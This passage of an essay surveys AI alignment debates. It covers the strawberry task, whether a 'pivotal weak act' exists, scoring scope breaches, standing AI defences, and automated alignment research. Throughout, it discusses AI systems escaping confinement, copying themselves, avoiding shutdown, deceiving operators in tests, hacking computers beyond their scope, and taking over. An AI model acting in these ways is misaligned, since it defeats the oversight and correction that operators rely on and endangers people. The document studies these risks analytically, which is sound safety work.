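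This objection is strong against the strawberry task as a definition of alignment, but weaker against it as a test for a limited system. Operators using an AGI for a pivotal act would not want it to abandon its instructions whenever it judged that a larger intervention would save more lives, because they chose a limited system to avoid relying on that judgement. The commenter claimed only that the task might take much more work to solve than a pivotal act requires, not that it was impossible.

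The same commenter found the goal unnatural. Even someone who understood human motivation deeply would struggle to raise a child who cared mainly about duplicating one strawberry. Training seems to produce habits of thought that become active in certain situations and keep steering towards more of the same result. An AI that has just planned and grown one strawberry still has those habits. The commenter thought it would be significantly easier to build an AI that breeds puppies, but even that AI would probably start planning the next puppy after breeding the first, and would notice that it couldn't breed another if someone switched it off.

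On this view, difficulty depends on the target. The commenter guessed that an AI that fills the future with dogs would be far easier to build than one that solves the strawberry problem, and only a little easier than one that makes lots of diamonds. Some people care about dogs, so there must be at least one way to produce minds that do, but there is no similar proof for the strawberry problem. The commenter gave no detailed argument for the ranking, which differs from Soares's more in emphasis than in order, since he also considers the diamond task easier than the strawberry one.

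Quintin Pope, a researcher who put the risk of AI causing doom at about 5%, makes a related objection in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that in deep learning, developers can instil a tendency roughly to the extent that they have examples of it. There are almost no examples of people duplicating strawberries, but many of people following instructions, doing research and avoiding harm. Pope would therefore train an AI on those broad aims, then have it work towards duplicating a strawberry through many steps of human-supervised research. He compares this with poetry, where the best AI poets are general language models asked to write a poem. He also doesn't want a method that works equally well for every goal, because it would work for someone who wanted an AI obsessed with making paperclips.

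Pope's plan is the most practical suggestion in the debate, and it partly answers the complaint about unnatural goals. The AI would only have to follow instructions about strawberries, including an instruction to stop, much as a builder finishes a wall without valuing walls above everything else. Pope and Soares still disagree about whether instruction-following learned from ordinary examples would survive in a system capable of copying living tissue. Pope thinks AI progress will stay smooth enough for current methods to keep up, and Soares doesn't. The strawberry task can't settle this in advance, because the crucial run would use a system nobody has tested at that level of capability.

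MIRI's critics also disagree about whether corrigibility is a stable target. One commenter considered it poorly defined and preferred to have an AI learn its user's preferences directly, while noting that MIRI believes this is harder. Another feared that training selects for systems that keep pursuing a goal while others interfere, a trait that helps a system win at Go but would make it dangerously resistant to correction. A defender of MIRI's view compared corrigibility to an empty swimming pool on top of a mountain, because a system that lands in the pool tends to stay there but one that misses slides all the way down. The defender still thought the pool was a much easier target than human values, which were more like a teacup. A more hopeful commenter replied that corrigibility would reinforce itself, because operators could use a corrigible system to make itself more corrigible.

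### What "nothing else" rules out

Taken literally, the last part of the task is impossible. The atoms for the strawberries have to come from somewhere, and the AI's computers use electricity. If the AI has to invent a new technology, that also changes the world, even if most of the research takes place in a simulation. One commenter complained that the task matches nothing people care about and has no clear limits.

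A defender replied that "nothing else" means the AI should not steer the large-scale state of the world or directly have a large effect on it. People could put plenty of materials into a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and have the AI work there. This boundary is usable but imperfect. The AI could still influence the world outside by sending a technician a persuasive message, and a design for self-copying machines could have enormous effects if somebody carried it out on a memory stick. The defender's version excludes indirect effects that the AI produces deliberately, so an evaluator would have to know what the AI was trying to do as well as where it did it.

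The critic preferred the coffee test associated with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes a cup of coffee with whatever it finds. People could easily see whether the robot had affected anything outside the house. But the defender pointed out that people could also give the robot a camera and steer it by remote control, so success would reveal little about how a much more capable system behaves.

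Even inside a perfect boundary, a goal that sounds small to a person gives an AI endless work if the AI tries to make success as likely as possible. When it is already 99.9% sure that the strawberries match, it can always examine them once more, build a better microscope, or guard the plate against anyone who might disturb it. The AI has to know when the result is good enough and stop, even though it has resources left.

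### Insight or a century of laboratory work

One LessWrong commenter doubted that the demand for cellular copying guarantees a dangerously powerful AI, as it is supposed to, and sketched how people might do the job with today's kind of science. They would obtain genetically identical strawberry ovules and grow them into fruit away from the parent plant, as researchers have partly done with tomatoes. They would strip the genome to the minimum that still makes a strawberry, keep conditions extremely constant, and use light to control when each cell divided. Then they would debug the process until two fruits came out the same. The commenter guessed this would take a thousand people a hundred years.

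Another reader suspected that tiny differences would grow with every division and ruin the match unless the system made corrections as it went. The commenter agreed that corrections would be needed and expected the exact plan to fail, but thought the failures would suggest better plans. On this account, the task is hard because it involves millions of small facts about strawberries, and it doesn't depend on one brilliant idea. If so, an AI might do it through a long series of modest steps that people could check.

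The plan would produce two strawberries that match each other, which satisfies the usual wording of the task but not the version Yudkowsky gave in the podcast interview that Pope criticised. There he described taking a particular strawberry and making another like it. Because that strawberry already exists, with all its accidental damage, nobody can grow a match by controlling conditions from the start. The AI would have to read the strawberry's cells and then build copies of them, which is much closer to the technology Yudkowsky has in mind.

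The time taken also matters, because a hundred thousand person-years of work spread over a century could not serve as a pivotal act if rivals will have AGI within two years. An AI that did the same work in two years would need the output of 50,000 people, and it could not just divide the job among 50,000 copies of itself, since fruit takes time to grow and each experiment depends on earlier ones. A deadline would therefore restore much of the need for a highly capable AI, whereas without one, success at the strawberry task may show only that someone worked on it for a long time.

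### How to score it

A scored version would need two results for every run, one for the strawberries and one for everything else the AI did. Before the run, the operators would write down which rooms, materials, computers and people the AI could use, how much energy and money it could spend, and its deadline. Ordinary work within those limits would count as part of the task. One group of judges would examine the strawberries without seeing the AI's records, and another would examine the records without knowing whether the strawberries matched, so that an impressive result wouldn't make anyone more forgiving.

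| | Stayed within scope | Acted outside scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Strawberries match** | Passes | Capable, but not restrained |
| **Strawberries don't match** | Restrained, but perhaps too weak to do harm | Fails on both |

The main figure would be the share of all runs that land in the top left cell. Averaging the two results would be a mistake, because a system could then make up for a serious breach by producing excellent fruit. Each breach should also have a severity rating, since a system copying itself to an outside computer is far more relevant to the purpose of the test than one using a few extra watts of electricity.

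Judges should count an attempt to leave the permitted area against the AI even if a lock or firewall blocked it, since the AI did not hold itself back. They should also leave the AI running after it finishes, with spare resources and an open way out, because switching it off immediately would hide whether it stops by itself. Some runs should include a shortcut outside the permitted area, because staying inside shows little restraint if the AI has no reason to leave.

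An AI that commits no breaches in 100 independent runs could still have a true breach rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a breach. Both figures assume that the AI behaves the same way in tests as in real use. An AI willing to deceive its operators might not, and the AI in Soares's story becomes willing to do so.

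### Reading a record of breaches

No AI can yet attempt the strawberry task, but many already carry out long computer tasks with limits on what they may access or change. Developers can score those tasks in the same way, although the results need careful interpretation.

Suppose a newer model completes an unrequested attack on a computer outside its scope in 20% of its runs, and an older model does so in 5%. The newer model isn't necessarily four times as willing to exceed its scope, because these figures count only attacks that a model both started and was skilled enough to finish. The older model may have tried and failed more often, in which case some of the increase reflects ability. This is another reason to count failed attempts. The distinction between willingness and ability hardly matters to the victims of an attack, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the next model will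 behave, since a constant tendency to overstep would become more dangerous with every gain in skill.

An AI can also exceed its scope while pursuing only its assigned task. It might break into a forbidden computer just because the files there would help it get a better score, and the "nothing else" condition should rule that out too. If several AIs working together all do this, judges shouldn't count them as independent failures, because one may have drawn in the others. An evaluation that rewards breaking into computers also creates an unusually strong incentive to overstep, and an AI doing somebody's accounts might never behave this way.

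If Soares's argument is right, poor results of this kind are stronger evidence than good ones. A clean record from today's models would do little to reassure him, because he expects the real trouble to begin only when an AI becomes much more general. A poor record would show that models have trouble with scope even on tasks far easier than copying living cells. Someone who shares Pope's view could reply that every recorded breach gives developers an example to train against. That would be a good answer if later models then stayed within their limits more often, including in situations their training hadn't covered.

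## Whether a task can be strong enough to matter and weak enough to be safe

The strawberry task is hard because it requires an AI that is very powerful but holds back. Developers could avoid needing that combination if they found a decisive task that could be done by an AI too weak to do much harm if it went wrong. Yudkowsky calls such a task a "pivotal weak act". In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, he argued that there are none.

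Let R be the least power an AI needs to do the task, and let S be the greatest power at which people would survive if the AI turned out to be misaligned. A pivotal weak act exists only if R ≤ S for some decisive task. The symbols aren't Yudkowsky's, and nobody can measure either quantity. He calls an AI below S "passively safe", meaning that its weakness protects people whatever it is trying to do.

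### The argument against weak acts

Yudkowsky starts from a deadline, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so groups with less and less computing power become able to build AGI. He guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If all the large developers held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed likely to prefer coordinating to destroying the world, but he was gloomy about what happens once the technology spreads further.

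A harmless AI such as the theorem-proving oracle does nothing about this deadline. R therefore depends on what it takes to stop the least careful developer. His example of a proposal that falls short is to have GPT-4 answer everybody on Twitter with scientifically literate arguments. A plan that stopped Facebook's AI laboratory, his example of a careless competitor, might still leave an open-source group able to destroy the world a year later.

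He also thinks S is low. An AI is above S if it can design nanotechnology, if it can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or if it understands people well enough to manipulate them like machinery and can exchange messages with them. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could win if they came to outnumber people, controlled more resources and worked together. If so, S depends on how many copies are running as well as on how capable each one is.

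Yudkowsky thinks developers can't build an AI with all the power the task needs and none of the power that makes it dangerous, because the methods that solve the problems people care about also solve other problems. For example, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. This premise lets him treat power as roughly one quantity and conclude that an AI with enough of it for the task also has enough to do harm.

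Developers can't safely train the AI on the task itself either. Failed attempts at nanotechnology are expensive, and developers couldn't try to disable the world's GPUs a thousand times without people noticing. The AI would have to learn on cheap, harmless problems, and both its skill and its good behaviour would have to carry over to the real task, which would be very different.

If all this is right, every decisive task has R > S. The operators will have to run an AI that could kill everyone and depend on its design to keep it from doing so. Yudkowsky compares this to running a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the conditions that keep it stable.

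### Why people haven't already done it

A quick test of any proposed weak act is to ask why people don't do it today. If they already have enough power to do it without a dangerous AI, they should go ahead now. A weak act that has to wait for AI must therefore require more power than people already have, but no more than an AI can safely have. Such an act needs an AI that can do something people were not close to working out for themselves, and Yudkowsky infers that an AI like that is too powerful to be safe.

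That inference does not hold as a general rule, since chess programs find moves that no human would find and are not dangerous. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that in this case the project has to stop other people who are about as capable as it is and do not want to be stopped. An AI that can reliably overcome them has to be good at something like conflict. This argument is persuasive for sabotage and threats, but less persuasive for scanning a brain, where nobody is resisting and any danger comes from the technology the AI has to invent.

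People may also lack labor, money or agreement rather than ideas. One engineer argued in a LessWrong discussion that working out a solution had taken less than 1% of the effort in every hardware and software project they had worked on, and that the rest went into building it, testing it and finding out why it failed. An AI that quickly designed a revolutionary machine would still have to wait for parts. Ordinary electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and some took a year or more during it.

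This makes R larger, since a decisive task takes factories and suppliers as well as thought. But the engineer pointed out that a misaligned AI would face the same delays before it could take over, so S is larger too, and the comparison between them may not change much. Another reader replied that nanotechnology would resemble life, which copies itself from common ingredients and doesn't need suppliers. If so, R and S are both smaller.

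### Trading technical for political ability

R depends on who is trying to do the task. Suppose the aim is to stop unlicensed training of large AI systems. A company acting alone would need an AI that could find every cluster of chips and disable it against the owner's wishes. If the major governments backed the plan, officials could walk in and turn the clusters off. The AI would only have to help find hidden ones, perhaps from records of electricity use, which is a much less dangerous ability than sabotage.

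A commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political ability, and an all-powerful world emperor would need no technical ability. Neither is plausible, so a realistic plan needs some of each, and having less of one means needing more of the other. Critch liked the idea and added that technical ability mostly helps an actor do good on its own, while political ability mostly helps preserve other people's boundaries and consent.

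R falls as political ability rises. If R falls below H, the plan needs no advanced AI. *The Problem*, which warns of what will follow if governments do not halt development, is close to this case.

The difficulty is where the political ability would come from. Another commenter replied to Critch that nearly everyone who talks about pivotal acts imagines a world like the present one, in which most organisations are not worried about extinction. Telling these people that the United Nations should do the job is little help, the commenter argued, because "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. When Critch suggested that humanity develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, Yudkowsky answered that Critch should first get a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous), which should be vastly simpler.

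Critch expects persuasion to become easier because, before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising abilities that it can show to influential outsiders who didn't believe in them. The commenter who proposed the trade-off was more cautious, suggesting that a shock does not make officials smarter but may change their priorities. On this view, people can build up some political ability in advance. Someone who already had vaccine factories, supply chains and trial designs when COVID-19 arrived, and who knew everyone at the regulator, would have won approval much faster.

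Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argues that policy is also more likely to work than force. A laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could use the same power to dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks that preferring force requires extreme confidence about how governments behave, and that Yudkowsky doesn't know enough to justify such confidence. He grants that effective restrictions would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks they are much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is by any route.

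That comparison shows where they disagree but doesn't settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky's estimate of survival already includes whatever chance he gives policy of working. The trade-off is still the best answer to his argument as he states it. He accepts that a complete, worldwide halt in hardware and software progress would remove the deadline, but he doesn't expect one.

### Useful before dangerous

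Another reply is that useful AI may not have to be dangerous, even if the political situation is as described. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) suggests that advanced AI may arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a limited job with limited resources, instead of as one agent with plans of its own. Some services would help design and improve others, so research could accelerate enormously without any single AI improving itself in pursuit of a goal.

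Christiano expects something similar. He thinks AIs will propose ideas, find problems with them and suggest changes in small ways well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he expects them to be able to speed up alignment research greatly too. He believes Yudkowsky is probably wrong about how useful AI will become before it is catastrophically dangerous.

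This also gives Christiano an answer about practice. He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he denies that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. Early AIs would train on small tasks with quick feedback on whether they succeeded. They would then combine these skills in large projects, with many humans involved at first and fewer later. Nobody would need a million attempts at nanotechnology, because no AI would have to learn the whole task at once.

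Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that careless developers will have these tools too. One reader asked Christiano how a half-capable AI would help if it mainly hastened the arrival of the AI that ends the world. Christiano answered that he didn't need AI to help alignment more than it helped everything else, and that speeding up good and dangerous work equally was a reasonable goal.

However, speeding up alignment and AGI research equally does not change which finishes first. Suppose alignment needs 20 years of research and dangerous AGI needs ten. If both go ten times faster, they take two years and one year, so AGI still comes first. To gain from faster research, people have to direct more of it towards safety, or use the time before AGI to change what developers are allowed to do. Christiano says that useful AI doesn't make the problem go away, but he argues that predictions of self-improving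 AI quickly reaching a lethal level leave out the help people will be getting from AI at the same time.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Christiano's post for LessWrong, doubts that AIs will help alignment research as much as they help other AI research. Goals in AI research, such as a higher score, may be much easier to specify than goals in alignment, which would make it easier to train AIs to pursue them. She also doubts that people can always divide a large problem into pieces and check each piece separately. That works for a formal proof, but to judge a complicated informal argument, a reader may first have to learn a new way of thinking about the subject, which nobody can do from a small extract.

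Kosoy also explains how the useful but safe period could be very short. In a simple model where progress speeds up further progress, capability x grows at the rate dx/dt = kx². The solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date T, and the time left from any level x is 1/(kx). Kosoy suggests that AI designed to be very good at improving itself could follow a second hyperbola, which begins below the ordinary one and later overtakes it. When the curves cross, the growth rate jumps, though capability itself does not. If k became ten times larger at that point, the time left would fall from, say, ten years to one.

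Drexler and Christiano have shown that R need not describe a single very capable AI, but they haven't shown that spreading the necessary power over thousands of smaller AIs is safe. If those AIs share a flaw and can coordinate, their combined power should be compared with S.

### Many improvements instead of one act

Christiano considers the whole idea of a pivotal act misguided. In his view, aligned AIs can reduce the danger through several contributions, none of which has to be decisive. They can advance alignment research, convincingly demonstrate the risk, and use up what he calls the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Free energy means opportunities nobody has taken yet, such as easy profits or poorly protected computers. If aligned AIs are already doing the profitable work and have repaired the weak software, an unaligned AI that arrives later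 has less to exploit.

The same process would hinder an aligned AI trying to act decisively. One commenter noticed that most opportunities would already be gone in a world shaped by AIs only slightly less powerful than it. Waiting therefore raises R for a project that still hopes to carry out one decisive act.

How much small improvements help depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% a year, which gives about an 11% chance of getting through ten years. If four independent measures each halve the yearly risk, it falls to 1.25%, and the chance of getting through ten years rises to 88%. Each measure contributes to this, though none achieves it alone. But over 50 years, the same 1.25% yearly risk leaves only a 53% chance of survival. Gradual improvement works if the risk keeps falling or the dangerous period ends for some other reason, but Yudkowsky expects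 the risk to rise as AGI gets easier to build.

The critic who preferred layers of defence to heroics also called the search for a pivotal act a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a neat one that is harder. Inventing machines that destroy GPUs is a neater problem than preventing an AI catastrophe, but it may well be harder. The critic challenged readers to name any pivotal act in the past three billion years. Bensinger considered history weak evidence about AGI, and thought that planning a particular act only seems harder because being specific makes the difficulties visible.

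Bensinger has a point that vague plans often look good because nobody has worked out how they end. But the critic's further objection applies directly to R and S. People in this debate tend to sort AIs into strong ones that can perform pivotal acts and weak ones that can't, and then sort safety tools into those that work on strong AIs and those that don't. Both distinctions lose information about the cases in between.

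S is probably not a sharp line. It would be more accurate to give the probability, at each level of power, that a misaligned AI would cause an unrecoverable disaster. If that probability is 5% at the power the task requires, the task isn't passively safe, but it might still be worth doing if the alternative is worse. Yudkowsky would gladly accept those odds. His argument works only if the probability is close to 100% by the time an AI can do anything decisive. If the probability rose gradually, many compromises that his version rules out would be possible.

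### A standing defence

If no single act ends the danger, aligned AIs might hold it off indefinitely. Kosoy prefers the term "AI defense system" because it leaves open what form the defence against unaligned AI takes and is less likely to start a political argument. She still thinks the system's aligned AI would have to be quite powerful. Her proposal widens the range of tasks people consider, but it does not by itself bring R below S.

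Christiano's version depends on what he calls competitive alignment, meaning that aligned AIs are about as good as unaligned ones at running factories, writing software and managing armies. People who used them could expect to hold their own against a smaller coalition using unaligned AI freely. The aligned AIs would also help laboratories negotiate and enforce agreements. Bensinger objected that equal ability is not enough if attackers have the advantage. He thought that even if, five years after AGI was invented, aligned AGIs were exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, somebody would have to perform a pivotal act immediately or everyone would die.

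Christiano replied that the same could be said of terrorists, who so far have not found a way to kill everyone. He expects societies to respond to each new threat with better protection, then with laws and treaties, and perhaps eventually with a strong world government. He also thinks calendar years are the wrong measure, because when AIs do most of the work, five years might contain as much thought and negotiation as centuries do now.

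Steven Byrnes, in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), gives reasons to doubt that defence would be easy. Destroying something is often simpler than protecting it, and an AI that doesn't need people can use weapons that would ruin the world for its defenders. The defenders also have to obey laws, respect property and keep the public's trust. Their AI might discover that the safest course is to break into millions of badly protected computers and repair them, but no company's lawyers would agree to that. People who can't be sure that their own AI is aligned also have good reason not to give it the freedom a fast defence requires.

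*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes what might happen if a defence like this failed to keep order. In its scenario, AGI spreads to many groups, each of which can hide while it improves its AI and its weapons. They face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which whoever attacks first probably wins. According to a later addition to the post, the first groups to control AGI will probably see this coming and attempt a pivotal act even if it is risky. That would make a standing defence hard to maintain, even among people who prefer it.

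There are some grounds for hope. A commenter on *Pivotal act intentions*, who later withdrew the comment, suggested that a safe leading project could deploy vaccines, promise to shut down any AI that attacks, and use its lead to grow faster than anyone else. In a follow-up, they admitted that caution takes time and money, which might let less careful projects overtake the safe one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that the law restrains defenders more than attackers, but treats the overall balance as uncertain and favours several layers of defence. It adds that misaligned AIs may attack too early, since an AI that expects its developers to replace it within months might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. Defenders would then face some threats while they could still beat them.

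In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues for reaching a decisive outcome by politically acceptable steps, and suggests an "AI immune system" as an example. Yudkowsky replied that this example was not politically acceptable either. In practice, a standing defence may differ little from a pivotal act. A defence strong enough to stop every dangerous AGI project has to be able to interfere with projects that have not yet attacked anyone, which is what people find alarming about pivotal acts.

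### A success that buys little time

So far, everyone has assumed that a successful act would at least give people time to think. Cederborg (2024), in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, questions that assumption too. His scenario assumes favourable conditions for the project. A group of people find ways to make themselves more intelligent, testing each new version on only a quarter of the group in case of side effects. They then build a limited AI that uploads them, keeps them sane and gives them unlimited time, with no threat from competitors. If a majority agrees, the AI will let them launch a sovereign AI with long-term goals of its own. A majority can also take away a member's vote.

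After the upload, the most recently enhanced members realise that the last treatment has changed their values. If the others find out, these members may lose their votes and any say over what the sovereign will do, so they have a reason to launch it quickly. Since they are the most capable minds in existence, they may be able to persuade the rest. They might even argue, truthfully, that further enhancement could produce someone with strange values.

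Their haste is dangerous because a popular design may have a flaw that nobody has noticed. Cederborg's example is a version of CEV that settles disagreements through a kind of parliament. For years, nobody noticed that it gave extra influence to anyone who values hurting other people for its own sake. People who can build an AI that does what it was designed to do aren't necessarily good at finding such flaws, just as the engineers who put a man on the moon weren't experts on how the project would affect society.

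Cederborg concludes that people should start analysing possible goals for a sovereign now. He acknowledges that his scenario is improbable because it is so detailed, but offers it as one example of a common problem. In a simpler case, a sovereign needs the support of two-thirds of voters, and a group that large is slowly shrinking. Its members may launch the sovereign they favour before they lose their two-thirds majority.

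The operators could prevent some of this by having the limited AI refuse any launch for a fixed period, say 100 years. A group that fears losing its influence would then gain nothing by rushing to launch. But it would still have a reason to seize control of the other groups during those 100 years, and the AI would have to recognise and prevent such attempts. This makes the decisive task more complicated than shutting down competitors. A more complicated task probably needs a more capable AI, so internal conflict also raises R.

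### What could change the estimates

Whether R ≤ S is a factual question, though nobody can look up the answer. Most of the premises imply predictions that people can check.

| Premise | What would weaken it | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Others soon catch up with the leader | Leads lengthen, or the computing power needed stays out of most groups' reach | Small groups reproduce leading systems within months |
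| A misaligned AI is lethal at a low level of power | People repeatedly stop capable AIs that have escaped, and repair the damage | Escaped AIs copy themselves and stay out of reach for long periods |
| Useful ability brings dangerous ability with it | AIs trained without certain knowledge do excellent research and remain poor at causing harm | Dangerous skills appear in AIs that nobody trained for them |
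| Small, checkable tasks don't add up to large inventions | Teams of limited AIs produce major inventions under supervision | Such projects stall until one AI takes charge of the whole problem |
| Attackers beat defenders | Defenders who obey the law win realistic exercises against equally good AIs | Attackers win even when defenders have better AIs |
| Governments won't act in time | States agree on limits and enforce them against their own companies | Serious incidents bring no binding limits |

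An incident that people survive shows only that one AI, in one situation, was not lethal, and if an AI is lethal, nobody will be left to revise the estimate of S. Developers therefore have to rely on warning signs. *The Problem* quotes one from Anthropic, whose safety rules associated a high level of danger with AI that can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. People could no longer count on correcting a mistake by switching such an AI off, though it would not necessarily kill everyone.

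The OpenAI models that broke into AISI's hardened network are general-purpose, which fits Yudkowsky's view that abilities spread from one kind of task to another, although OpenAI may have trained them on similar problems. But nobody was defending the network during the test, so the result is weak evidence about whether attackers would beat defenders who had comparable AIs.

Developers could test the confinement premise more directly. The commenter who proposed trading technical for political ability suggested removing computer code from an AI's training data, on the principle that an AI, like a phone app, should have as few permissions as its job allows. If the AI could still do useful biology but could not write a computer virus, the useful ability would be separable from the dangerous one, at least in that case. Researchers would also have to check how easily the AI could learn to code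 from a manual.

Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act exists differs from the other premises because a single good example would refute it. His evidence is that people have searched and found none, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a weak act if one existed. Suppose somebody initially thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists. If the search had a 90% chance of finding it, its failure should reduce the estimate to about 9%. If the search had only a 50% chance, the estimate should fall to about 33%. The people who searched were a small group, mostly looking for things a laboratory could do with its own AI, and they gave much less attention to what governments could do with a weak AI.

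## Using AI to do alignment research as the decisive task

The fifty uploaded researchers in Arbital's example would work out how to align AI. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic would like AI systems to do that work directly, without uploading anyone. The idea appeals to people who want a decisive task that a fairly modest AI could do. A research system produces papers, code and experimental results, which people can review before acting on them.

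In 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed building an AI aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AIs. He called this a "minimum viable product", the business term for the simplest version of a product that is still useful. He thought people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment by themselves, so he looked for an easier goal that could lead to one.

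Such an AI would not have to be smarter than the best human experts. It could work faster than they do and try many things at once, and a laboratory could sample a million ideas from it and keep the best. Alignment had more promising projects than people to work on them, and Leike wanted to use computing power to make up for the shortage. The AI would not have to be trustworthy in every way either. It would not need access to the open internet, and it could withhold some of what it knew as long as it was sometimes helpful.

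OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) gives the goal as solving alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team would first build a trustworthy alignment researcher of about human ability, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". He did not know how to align an AI vastly smarter than people, but he thought people only had to align the next generation of models, which was a substantially easier problem.

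Leike and Sutskever both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team less than a year after it was formed. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he has continued to work on automating alignment research. The team's end is little evidence of whether the method works, but it shows how quickly a company can withdraw the time and computing power the method depends on.

### The loop, one generation at a time

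*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a critique of the process by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, gives the clearest description of it. The paper numbers the successive AIs, starting with Agent 0.

1. Developers build Agent 0, which can write code, run experiments and design tests, and they confirm that it is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
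2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on methods for aligning Agent 1, which is somewhat more capable.
3. The people and agents combine their evidence into an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the probability is high enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, and it joins the workforce that studies Agent 2.
5. They repeat the process, and people hand over a larger share of the research each time.

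Early on, people choose the targets and decide what the results mean. Later, the agents invent new measurements and write most of the safety assessments, while people review their work much as a funder reviews the research it funds. The step from one agent to the next has to stay small so that each agent can do the research its successor requires.

Mistakes carry over from one round to the next. If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being right, ten in a row would all be right only about 60% of the time. At 99%, the figure would be about 90%. Real assessments would not be independent, because an agent that wrongly passed would then help assess its successor.

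In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP" for a demanding version of Leike's product. It is an AI that can safely do every kind of thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would qualify as one. Anyone who thinks people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided should therefore accept that they could build an alignment MVP too.

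That argument implies that one goal is easier than the other, but it doesn't show that either is achievable, and the easier one might be nearly as hard as the other. Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own. He also expects that any AI able to take control from people could do alignment research at the level of the top experts. If so, somebody will probably have a capable enough AI for at least a while before any disaster. The question is whether they can get good research out of it safely.

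### Whether research alone would be decisive

A method for aligning AGI does not stop anyone from building an AGI without it. Arbital counted the uploaded researchers as pivotal partly because no other copies would exist. Automated researchers would probably be ordinary leading AI models, and competitors would have similar ones within months. If Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years is about right, the leading project would have to complete enough rounds of the loop and act on what it had learned within that time.

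A project that used AI to solve alignment could then use its newly aligned AI for one of the more forceful acts, in which case the research would be preparation for a pivotal act rather than a substitute for one. Or it could give the method to its rivals, which would end the danger only if they used it. They would be most likely to use it if it were cheap and barely reduced their systems' abilities, but a single project that ignored it could still cause a catastrophe.

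Automated research might also help if it fails to solve alignment. Carlsmith points out that even AIs well short of an alignment MVP could gather evidence that a particular approach is dangerous, or that alignment is too hard to solve in the time available. Governments might act on such evidence, and if it led them to stop AI development, it would do more to end the acute risk period than a technique that only careful laboratories adopted. Carlsmith thinks that restraining AI capabilities would remain extremely important even after automation succeeded.

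### Whether the work requires dangerous thinking

In his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested a pivotal act in which an AI makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that a project able to do this safely should first do something else that needed less alignment. He would rather have a superintelligence design nanomachines. He considered that lethally dangerous too, but he thought alignment research would require the system to write code for AIs and model human psychology in great detail, and designing nanomachines would not. He expected that the first alignment method to work in practice, if there ever was one, would consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it did not need.

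Ngo thought alignment research might be safer for an AI to do than it sounded because it involved solving intellectual problems rather than bringing about events in the world. A system trained mainly to make predictions could lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world. A plan powerful enough to save the world can also kill people who carry it out without understanding it, even if the AI that wrote it never acts for itself.

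Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed less about weak systems than about strong ones. Yudkowsky thought that an AGI with the general intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo argued that evolution had done very little to shape human brains for science and much more to shape them for gaining power, so an AI as good at science as Einstein should be easier to build than one equally good at conquest. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said Ngo would keep overestimating the gap until he understood what the two skills have in common.

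Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher who later joined the discussion, made a more limited claim that is easier to defend. He argued that precautions such as having an AI propose plans without carrying them out raise the level of intelligence at which a misaligned AI becomes deadly, though they don't solve alignment. To do harm, the AI would have to devise plans subtle enough to fool the people who follow them. Shah thought there was a real chance that such precautions would be enough until AI could perform a pivotal act.

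Carlsmith accepts that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than most science, including psychology, game theory and computer security. But AI models already learn about these subjects from internet text in their training, and he thinks the additional risk is worth taking. He also argues that although alignment researchers as a group want a good long-term future, an AI can run an experiment for them without wanting anything beyond the end of the experiment. Yudkowsky would expect this to stop being true as the experiments became harder and the AI had to choose more of them for itself.

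### Whether people can check the results

Leike is optimistic because he thinks judging research is easier than producing it. Some people doubted that humans could judge alignment proposals. Leike argued that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI assistance, they won't recognise one from human researchers either, and alignment is in trouble however people pursue it.

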